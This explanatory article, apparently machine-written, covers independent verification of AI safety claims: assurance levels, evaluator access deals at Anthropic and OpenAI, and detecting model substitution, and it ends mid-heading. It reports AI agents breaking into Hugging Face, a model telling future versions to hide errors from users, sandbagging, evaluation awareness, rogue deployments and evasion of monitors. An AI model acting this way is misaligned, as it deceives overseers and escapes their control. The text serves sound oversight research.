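# What independent verification can and cannot establish about AI alignment and catastrophic risk

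## What independent verification is, and the claims it is asked to support

Independent verification of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people whom a developer does not control check its claims about its AI systems. These systems are mostly large models, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that a company sets by training the model on data. Engineers cannot yet read the weights as they would a blueprint, so a company that calls its model safe is drawing a conclusion from tests, records and argument. An outside verifier tries to determine whether that conclusion is justified. This has become harder since companies began running models as agents, giving them tools such as a web browser or a command line and letting them carry out long tasks with little supervision.

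### Verification, evaluation, audit and assurance

People in the field use terms like "verification" loosely, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable set of definitions. It defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. For example, a company states how much computing power it used for a training run, and someone checks the figure. The verifier must obtain or test the evidence itself, not just read the company's summary and find it plausible.

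Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses a model, a system or an organisation. It does not need to start from a claim. Someone who gives a model a hundred hacking puzzles and counts how many it solves has evaluated it, whether or not its developer has said anything about hacking. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, researchers typically give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some look for abilities, some look for bad behaviour, and others examine the company's safety procedures instead of the model.

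Verification starts from somebody's claim, so it can be no more useful than that claim. Brundage and colleagues imagine a company that says only "we thought about safety before deploying this system". A verifier might confirm this quickly, but the public would learn almost nothing. They therefore want auditors to judge companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own claims.

An audit is a larger exercise in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, then reports whether the information is accurate or whether the organisation meets a standard. An audit can also examine things other than a model. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) lists audits of a system's abilities and alignment, training design, deployment plans, security, and the institutions that govern all of these.

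Verification produces assurance, which is the confidence that a sceptical outsider can reasonably place in the result. Assurance comes in degrees. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels. They put the best practice of late 2025 at the first level and think the top two are not yet feasible. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. You therefore learn little from hearing that a company "passed an audit" unless you also know the level. Financial auditors have long had a similar problem, which they call an expectations gap, because the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud and auditors promise much less.

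### Who does the checking

Andrew Freedman, who heads a non-profit that promotes independent verification, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Some are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. Non-profits do much of the remaining work. SecureBio tests what models can do in biology. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has a wider range, and its published list of 2026 work includes tests of new models before release, reviews of companies' risk reports, attempts to defeat companies' monitoring systems, and a proposal for how outsiders might investigate a model after an incident. Commercial firms, including the consultancy Accenture, have also entered the field. Academics contribute mainly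 by studying whether the tests measure what they are supposed to. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford University, told NPR that nobody has yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

Brundage and colleagues recommend private auditing under public oversight, similar to the auditing of company accounts. They argue against leaving the job to governments because public agencies struggle to recruit and keep experts and to match the industry's pace, and because it would be unwise to concentrate so much power over AI in one institution. They also think that private audits without public supervision would come to provide only the appearance of scrutiny. Many of these researchers work for organisations that already do this kind of assessment or would like to, which is a reason to treat the recommendation with some care, though the point about expertise is hard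 to dismiss.

Developers also check themselves, and their own staff usually see far more than outside assessors do. However, Apollo Research points out that internal auditors may go easy on a project because they do not want colleagues to see them as slowing it down. Outsiders do not face that particular pressure, but freedom from the developer's control is only a minimum requirement for independence, and people can still disagree about whether an assessor is independent enough. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), for instance, objected that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, could in many cases approve the individual researchers who were to assess it.

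### Harm by people and harm by models

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. AI could contribute to such harm through misuse or misalignment. In misuse, a model helps a person who intends to do damage, for example by supplying the missing steps in making a biological weapon. In misalignment, a model pursues goals, or uses means, that neither its developers nor its users intended. The same malicious code could result from misuse, if a criminal asked for it, or from misalignment, if an agent wrote it unasked to stop a rival program that was interfering with its task.

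The distinction between misuse and misalignment matters to a verifier because it changes how far the model can be relied on. The model can be part of the defence against misuse, since the company trains it to refuse and the tester checks those refusals by posing as a criminal. When the concern is that the model itself is misaligned, its refusals and its own account of what it is doing are weak evidence.

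Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the danger of misalignment inside a powerful organisation that relies on AI to write large amounts of critical code. A model there might manipulate decisions or plant security flaws, raising the chance of a later catastrophe. Anthropic allows for three causes: the model might pursue dangerous goals persistently and strategically, pursue them only occasionally in some situations, or make fairly innocent mistakes where the stakes are very high. Brundage and colleagues classify misalignment as unintended system behaviour. They use "unintended" to mean unintended by humans; the system may be acting quite coherently towards a goal of its own.

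As late as October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's safety policy had so far come into force mainly over misuse by people. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. A wave of admissions about similar episodes followed, including one involving an Australian government website, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* recounts. In September, executives of six companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Anthropic announced that it would embed evaluators from Accenture, and in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Verification of misalignment had been a subject for specialists, but within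 a few months companies had publicly committed to it, before anyone had settled exactly what the evaluators should be able to confirm.

### One safety claim in six parts

Suppose that a developer has trained a model, M, and has not released it to the public. Inside the company M writes and reviews code, runs experiments, and has a command line and an account on the company's computing cluster. The developer announces that the catastrophic risk from M, used in this way, is low. No single test could confirm that sentence. It depends on several others:

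1. M is the model that the verifiers tested.
2. M acts within the authority that people have given it, and the company's records capture its actions.
3. M lacks certain capabilities, such as the ability to copy itself to outside computers and keep running there.
4. M has no hidden harmful aims.
5. The safeguards around M work: if it tried something dangerous, they would stop it or alert someone in time.
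6. Therefore the catastrophic risk from M is low.

M is invented, but real assessments work in much the same way. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes four claims that Apollo Research is to assess at OpenAI. All four are about subversion, which means a model covertly working against its developers' intentions. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The first two bear on claim 4 in M's case, the third on claim 2, and the last on claim 5.

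METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity, which correspond closely to claims 3, 4 and 5. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. Claims 1 and 2 have to be established first, because if the company is running a different model from the one that METR or anyone else examined, the evidence about means and motive is about the wrong model.

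### From facts to forecasts

Some of the six claims are harder to check than others, and the difference has little to do with effort. Claim 1 is about a model's weights, which are files on a computer, and two files are either identical or not. Verifiers may have trouble getting access to the right files, and companies change their systems so often that, as Brundage and colleagues warn, an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Still, everyone can agree in advance on what would settle the question.

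Claim 2 is about M's behaviour. Each event is again a plain fact, such as whether M opened a certain server and whether somebody with the power to permit it had done so. But the claim covers everything M did, so the verifier must also confirm that nothing material is missing from the record. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem. The log alone doesn't reveal an omission, because a log that leaves out an event looks the same as one from a day when the event didn't happen.

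Claim 3 also concerns behaviour, but behaviour that M could produce and may never have produced. If M copies itself to an outside computer even once in a test, it has the capability. Failing the test is weaker evidence that M lacks the capability, because the testers may have been bad at elicitation (getting a model to show the most it can do) or M may have been sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The tests also have to represent conditions elsewhere, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to make sure results mean much outside the settings in which researchers obtained them.

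Claim 4 is about a disposition, meaning what M would do if circumstances were right. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a manufacturer can find out how fragile by breaking a few from the same batch, because a glass behaves the same way in the laboratory as in the kitchen. A model may behave differently under test. It may show evaluation awareness, recognising that it is being tested, and behave well for that reason alone. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written in an open statement quoted by NPR that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. Mallen is more hopeful about current AIs. He thinks there is fairly strong evidence that when they cheat on a task, they are not doing it for the sake of any very long-term goal beyond that task. The two views are compatible, because Mallen's judgement is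 about today's models and Selsam's worry is that the evidence for such judgements will get worse. Claim 4 is also broader than Mallen's judgement, which covers only one sort of aim.

The fifth claim seems easier to verify than the fourth, since safeguards are ordinary software and procedures that people can attack to see what happens. Anthropic's risk report on its own systems lists measures including automatic monitoring of the use of its coding agent, monitoring of proposed code changes, and security monitoring. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking such safeguards at Anthropic, and later one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks doing so at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises found previously unknown vulnerabilities. But the claim is about what would happen if M tried, and the human attacker is a substitute for M. Three weeks of attacks by a skilled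 person may be a hard test or an easy one, depending on how capable M is and on whether M helped to write the monitoring code.

Claims 3, 4 and 5 back one another up, because a model with harmful aims and no dangerous capabilities can do little, and good safeguards may contain one that has both. But errors in the three claims are unlikely to be independent, because a model with hidden aims has a reason to sandbag on capability tests and to look for gaps in the monitoring. Suppose, for illustration, that a verifier gives each claim a one-in-ten chance of being false. If the errors were independent, all three claims would be false together one time in a thousand. If instead claims 3 and 5 each have an even chance of being false when claim 4 is false, independently of each other, the figure is one in forty. Claim 4, which is the hardest of the three to check, therefore also affects how far one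 can trust the evidence for the other two.

Claim 6 is a forecast, and despite its "therefore", it does not follow logically from the first five claims. They could all be true and M could still make an innocent mistake, in Anthropic's sense, at a bad moment, or a thief could steal the weights and use them. A verifier can judge whether the forecast is reasonable on the evidence, as METR (2026) did for Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiment. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. It is sensible to consider such evidence, but there is none for M because it has not been released.

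The forecast also needs updating as its subject changes. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as very low in February 2026 and as low in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the August report it disclosed an internal model that it had no plans to release, which puts Anthropic in much the same position as M's developer. The February rating may have been right when Anthropic made it, but anyone still relying on it in the autumn was relying on a judgement that the company no longer held.

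## Obtaining access, independence and the right to publish

Outsiders cannot check the six claims about M unless its developer gives them access, because the developer has not released M and keeps the logs, training data and monitoring software on its own machines. Before testing starts, the developer and the verifier negotiate what the verifier will see, whom it may talk to and what it may tell the public. These terms limit what the report can show, however good the tests are.

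### What each kind of access lets a verifier conclude

Black-box access, the least a developer can offer, lets the verifier send inputs to M and read its outputs, roughly as a customer would. This can be enough to show that M has a capability, but it is much less useful for showing that M lacks one. The verifier also can't always tell whether a refusal came from the model itself or from a separate filter that blocked the answer.

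Developers can make black-box access more informative without handing over the weights. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outsiders early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Testers working on cyber and biological risks tried models with and without safeguards to separate the models' capabilities from the effects of the safeguards. Some organisations also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. According to OpenAI, this let them identify cases of sandbagging or scheming that they might not have found any other way.

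White-box access goes further by letting the verifier inspect or alter the weights and the internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued for it in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor with the weights can calculate which change to a prompt would push the model hardest towards a forbidden answer, whereas a black-box tester has to guess. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see whether a capability that seemed absent was only suppressed. The organisation that became METR ran into the limits of black-box access with GPT-4 in 2023. According to a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky capabilities.

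Even with the weights, a verifier can't tell how a model came to behave as it does. Suppose a model never resists being shut down in a test designed to tempt it to resist. It may be generally willing to be switched off, or its developer may have trained it on that test. John Steidley, chief of staff at the research group Palisade Research, says in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* that only access to training data and evaluation logs can show whether a company has trained a model to do well on a test of shutdown resistance. The same records help to establish when a worrying behaviour first appeared.

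Records from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring process rewards some attempts, are particularly useful because they show which behavior was rewarded. If M received high scores for transcripts in which it deceived the scorer, a verifier who has the transcripts and scores can find them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes a case that OpenAI reported from training, in which its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself, advising them to hide errors from users. A tester with access only to the finished model might never have found such a note.

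Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses cases like this to argue for placing external evaluators inside AI companies. External testers used to receive the final checkpoint shortly before release. But a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company long before that, such as by tampering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where it runs. Evaluation awareness is a further problem. Apollo Research concludes that final-checkpoint testing could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow that an embedded evaluator would have caught it, since the break-in happened despite the presence of OpenAI's own staff.

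Interviews with staff can provide evidence of whether a company follows its written policies. If a policy requires someone to approve each risky experiment, an engineer can say whether anyone waits for the approval. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". Interviews are the only kind of access likely to reveal something the verifier didn't know to ask for. But an employee can be mistaken or hold a grudge, so interviews are most useful when they lead to a log or file that the verifier can check.

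In October 2026, METR described how it would like to assess the alignment of a company's unreleased models, in order to understand the worst plausible outcomes from the developer's agents. According to Mother Jones, METR wants evaluators ideally to have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. An employee who notices something odd can run a new experiment the next day, while a verifier who must request each experiment separately will mostly test ideas they had before arriving.

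### What the auditor still takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), which combine these kinds of access into packages. The levels are clearest when compared by what an auditor of M would still have to believe without checking.

At AAL-1, or limited assurance, the auditor has a few weeks. It can query several versions of M, read their chains of thought, switch the safety filters on and off, and ask key staff who is responsible for what. It would notice dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. It relies on the company's statements for almost everything else. Brundage and colleagues say that such an audit cannot detect capabilities that need skilled elicitation, differences between documents and actual practice, undisclosed models or training runs, or any deliberate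 concealment. An honest conclusion would therefore be narrow, for example that in three weeks of queries the auditor found no evidence that M could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

An AAL-2 audit, which gives moderate assurance, takes months and covers the company's practices as well as the model. The auditor sees more of M's workings than a customer can, including the scores M gives each possible next word, and can remove the safeguards. The auditor also receives samples of logs, minutes of decisions, and records of past incidents and of how the company allocated its computing power. It interviews people across the company and repeats a sample of the company's own tests to check that staff ran them as described. An auditor at this level can catch much error and wishful thinking. It must still trust that the samples are fair and that nobody has set out to deceive it, since Brundage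 and colleagues warn that both lower levels are unlikely to detect fraud.

At the third level, high assurance, the lead auditor stays for years, has white-box access to every model, and may examine any system, process or decision that concerns it. It can interview all relevant staff and read internal communications about safety in real time. Cryptographic records support the company's account of its training runs, and the auditor's certificate lapses automatically when something important changes. The auditor must still take some things on trust, mainly that the logging software and the chips it runs on are reliable, and that no one keeps a second, hidden set of records.

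Very high assurance, AAL-4, drops that assumption too. Several audit teams inspect data centres at short notice. The company does not choose the teams, and they share no tools or suppliers. They take some of the hardware apart to look for tampering, attack their own verification methods, and offer bounties to whistleblowers who reveal computing power the company has not accounted for. Brundage and colleagues call this level "treaty-grade". In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

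They want company-wide audits partly to avoid an error they call portfolio blindness. A developer runs many models at once, and its internal tools often have wider permissions than its public product. An auditor may correctly find that the public product is well controlled but leave readers with the impression that the whole company is. Such an audit would miss a model like M, which has a command line and an account on the cluster.

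The levels measure how hard it would be for the company to mislead the auditor. They are less informative about whether the auditor's tests can answer the question. With everything in AAL-4, a verifier could be nearly certain that it had the real M and a full record of M's training, but it would still need a method for telling from these whether M has hidden harmful aims. Access is therefore necessary for claim 4, but how much it helps depends on the science of the later tests.

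### The terms at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with employee-like access. Sam Altman publicly pledged that OpenAI, which he runs, would do the same.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team this kind of access. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools. According to CNA, their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with alignment colleagues, so METR can follow up a chance remark without first asking permission.

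UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-tier system for evaluators. Those in the bottom tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, and Anthropic has given up the right to block its publications. Anthropic may ask METR to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, but METR may say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

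METR's right to complain about redactions makes a favourable report more informative. Without that right, a favourable report could mean that METR found nothing wrong, or that it found something and had to cut it. If METR is free to complain and doesn't, readers can mostly discount the second possibility. They still can't examine the missing evidence, so they are relying on METR's judgement and on its willingness to embarrass a company whose office it works in.

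The word "evaluator" thus covers very different arrangements at the same company, so when Anthropic says that outsiders have assessed a model, it matters a great deal whether they came from the top tier or the bottom one.

### The terms at OpenAI

A year earlier, OpenAI's standard terms were much tighter. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required testers to submit their work for written approval before publication. They classed the outputs of unreleased models, and anything testers discovered by using those models, as confidential. Another excerpt made the terms of the agreement confidential, so a tester bound by it could not freely tell readers which restrictions it had worked under. Readers would therefore struggle to tell why the tester had not addressed a given point.

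The four agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 loosen these rules to different degrees, and they differ in what they cover.

Apollo Research has the largest team, with six people working for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the pilot, which tests the four claims about subversion set out earlier and also covers attempts to subvert the controls on a model's successors. To check the claims, the team will examine training code and data, transcripts and rewards from reinforcement learning, and models used inside the company, and it can query checkpoints. It will write one report on what training encouraged and another on testing, internal use and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind subversion. UA.News reports that OpenAI may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but has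 agreed not to withhold or redact information merely because it is unfavourable.

Apollo's team can suggest OpenAI employees to speak to, but may speak only to those OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. As thezvi quotes the agreement, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

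The attestation rule sensibly prevents a mistaken casual remark from being published as fact, but it also makes interviews much less useful for finding what a company would rather not discuss. An engineer who knows that monitoring was off for a week has to be on the approved list or accept that the company will hear about the contact. Her statement then needs either the company's signature or a log that proves it, and that log may be missing.

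Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to assess OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and can read many transcripts from earlier training and testing. They may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused, and it can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

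Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to redactions, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those results will go to the committee instead. If the same terms applied to M, a verifier could find serious evidence against claim 4, tell a few people connected with the company, and publish a report that did not mention M. The two organisations plan a longer assessment with wider access in early 2027.

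METR's role at OpenAI is narrower than its role at Anthropic. Its alignment assessment covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can sample checkpoints, transcripts and records from the systems that monitor for misalignment. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is less than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed in October. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet settled its scope.

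The fourth organisation, Goodfire, makes tools for interpreting what happens inside models. It will monitor training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of them. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but an organisation that helps fix a training run is poorly placed to certify it afterwards.

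On Brundage and colleagues' scale, METR's position at Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2, with some features of AAL-3, such as open contact with staff. Apollo's pilot is as long as an AAL-2 assessment and includes some of the same records, but it doesn't let Apollo freely choose whom to interview. Transluce's six weeks fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. None of these arrangements gives the outside organization authority to examine whatever concerns it.

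### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Many safety researchers say that it did not. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, and he regards checking this as an evaluator's primary job. He still thinks the partners are credible and the investigations valuable, and he notes that no one forced OpenAI to arrange them.

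OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and share what it learns. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees and have a process for getting statements about things they have heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

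This partly justifies the pilots, because a company with no standards to follow may reasonably start small, although OpenAI had already let outside investigators work on site after the Hugging Face attack. It is less convincing as an answer about the pledge, because Altman promised employee-like access and Transluce, which accepted the terms, says it doesn't have that access. Anthropic's agreement with METR a month earlier also shows that a frontier company can offer considerably more.

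The dispute sharpened because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One, Tomek Korbak, had been the investigators' technical contact. According to thezvi, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during a safety collaboration with outsiders. He leaves open whether the dismissals were justified. All three researchers see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to walk back quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access that the company had already promised publicly.

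Former employees in a dispute with a company are not neutral witnesses, but they did see the negotiations. The effect on verification doesn't depend much on who was right. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, its remaining staff have learned that sharing the wrong thing with an evaluator can get them fired. They may not know exactly what they are allowed to share, so most will say less than the rules permit.

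### Money and dependence

Access makes a verifier better informed but can also make it more dependent on the company that grants it. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's policy in 2025 was to offer all its outside assessors compensation, either direct payment or free use of its models, and never to make payment depend on the results. Some declined the money. Transluce is taking no money for its pilot, although OpenAI is covering its computing costs and providing the devices.

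A flat fee ensures that assessors aren't paid more for good news, but an assessor that hopes for another contract next year still has a reason to be agreeable. Brundage and colleagues therefore want assessors to disclose their financial relationships, to work on standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and to observe a cooling-off period before moving between auditing and industry. OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the protocols for its pilots. Goodfire shows why such rules are useful. According to The Information, a technology news site that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire, to its credit, turned it down. But a company that might sell itself to the firm it is assessing has an interest in staying on good terms with that firm.

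Accenture, which Anthropic has also chosen as an evaluator, is a harder case. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership under which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its people to use Claude and help its clients adopt it. Accenture is so large that it hardly depends on Anthropic for its survival, so it might pass a test of financial independence. But it earns money when clients trust Claude, and a damning report would hurt that business. Its assessors may well be scrupulous, but readers of a favourable report would still want to know about the partnership.

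Non-profits that take no fee can still depend on the companies they evaluate. An organisation such as METR needs companies to keep giving it access, because without access it has much less to report. This dependence can matter even if no developer makes a threat. One remedy is to oblige companies to maintain access even after an unwelcome report, though a voluntary agreement can only partly secure this.

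### Six people and a great deal of paper

Even a fully independent verifier can review only a limited amount of material. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, two from METR and one from another non-profit, at first had two days on site and eventually had six, or at most eighteen working days between them. Mother Jones reports that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which the investigators themselves said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

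Apollo's pilot is far larger, at about twenty-four person-months if all six people stay for the full four months. That seems reasonable for a defined set of claims about selected models, but very little for a whole company. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs makes a similar objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Krell answers that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure, and that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Krell's firm sells security services, and others quoted in the article were delighted with the arrangement, but his point about the number of evaluators is hard to dispute.

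If a small team cannot examine everything, it can narrow the question, as Apollo has done, or examine a sample. It should say what it left out, because readers will otherwise assume that it looked everywhere. Reviewing the company's methods can also save effort. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it trained versions of them to be as dangerous as it could. It asked outsiders to criticise how it had done this, since few organisations could have repeated the work, and changed the procedure in response to their comments. Such a review can show that a method is sound, but the main evidence that the company followed the method is still the company's word.

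### Why developers keep things back

Some secrecy protects the public. A full account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon would help people who want to build one. Anthropic gives this as a reason for withholding evidence, along with the commercial sensitivity of information about computing and training. Its solution is to show the evidence to evaluators, who then publish their reasoning and conclusions. Brundage and colleagues accept that much of the detail is legitimately confidential. They report that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, and each additional person with access to model weights adds another way for the weights to leak.

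This is a good argument for controlling where verifiers work and what they take away with them. A company can keep sensitive material on its own machines, admit only part of the audit team, and require those members to keep specific details confidential. Financial auditors and prospective buyers of companies routinely work under such restrictions. The argument is much weaker for letting the company choose which employees a verifier may talk to, or keep secret that an unreleased model failed a test. Reporting only that M tried to disable its monitoring would give a competitor or a terrorist almost no help.

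### What the law adds

So far, every right described here exists because a company granted it. OpenAI presents its pilots as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the document behind the six companies' September pledge. But the accord is voluntary and leaves each company to negotiate its own terms.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, conduct adversarial testing, and assess and reduce Union-wide risks, but it doesn't require an outsider to do the evaluating. Companies may sign a code of practice as a way of showing that they comply. Signatories commit to bringing in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for evaluators and found none. The code calls for "appropriate" access but leaves largely unclear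 what that means in practice, so a signatory and its evaluator could both cite the code while disagreeing about nearly everything in this section.

The Act gives the European Commission stronger powers of its own. The Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, demand access that extends to source code, and fine a company that refuses. This puts companies under a standing obligation, which voluntary agreements do not. However, the Act's duties apply mainly to models that a company places on the European market, so they may not cover a model like M while its developer uses it only inside the company.

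California's AB 1405, in its 2025 form, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a channel for reporting their misconduct. These measures address the quality of auditors more than their access to models. SB 813, another California bill from that year, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify developers, who would gain some protection in lawsuits in return. This protection would give companies a reason to submit to inspection, but also to look for the most lenient inspector.

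Courts can also compel access. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. In such a lawsuit, the state can demand documents and question employees under oath, whether or not the company has put them on a list. This is the most forceful form of access, but it usually comes after the harm has occurred.

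## Confirming which model is running and how it was trained

Test results alone can't establish claim 1, that M is the model the verifiers tested, no matter how much access the verifiers had. The company's engineers may be using a different version from the one the developer loaded onto the test machine. This can happen without dishonesty, for example if the developer compressed the weights to save money or trained M a little further after the tests. But a developer that wanted a clean report could also give the verifiers a safer model than the one it uses.

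### Recognising a model by its answers

Customers of AI services face a version of this problem, because a provider can advertise one model and secretly answer with a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests ways a customer might detect the substitution when the provider is trying to hide it.

Asking the model its name reveals at best which family it belongs to, and the provider can add a hidden instruction telling it to give another name. Software that recognises models by their style does better, and in earlier work it told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. But when Cai and colleagues tested such software on telling a model from a quantized copy (one whose weights the provider has rounded to cut running costs), its accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. Scores on standard tests hardly changed either, and a provider can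 recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. A statistical comparison of many outputs became useless once the provider used the quantized copy for as little as one request in five.

The probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word are much more revealing, because even small changes to the weights affect them. However, many providers don't release these probabilities, and the tester also needs a genuine copy of the model for comparison.

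Text-only tests have since improved. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a method that collects 200 replies and uses a trusted copy of the advertised model to calculate how improbable each one is. Honest providers choose different settings, which tend to shift the scores of all the replies together, so the method corrects for that shift and then counts the replies that still look very improbable. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the replies, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. However, it almost never detected the substitute in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. That is close to the case that should worry a verifier of M.

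The method also requires the weights of the advertised model, so an outsider could not apply it to a closed model like M.

### A fingerprint of the weights

A developer can commit to a particular set of weights with a cryptographic commitment. The simplest kind uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string.

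Before testing begins, M's developer computes the hash of M's weights and gives it to the verifier. The hash reveals almost nothing about the weights, but the developer can no longer swap them unnoticed. The verifier computes the hash again on the test machine to confirm it has the right file. Months later, an inspector inside the company can hash the weights on the cluster and compare the result with the original hash.

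Hashing a model's weights takes very little computation, and the mathematical assumption behind it is about as safe as any in computing. The practical assumption that the inspector is hashing the file the company's chips are using is weaker, because a company could keep the committed weights on one disk and run a different model from another.

The commitment should also cover the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model) and the tools, because changing either can change what M does without changing its weights. Harmless compression changes the hash just as much as malicious modification does. A mismatch therefore means that the old test results may not apply, but it doesn't show whether the change matters. The hash also doesn't identify the person an agent is acting for, which requires separate records.

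### Evidence signed by the chip

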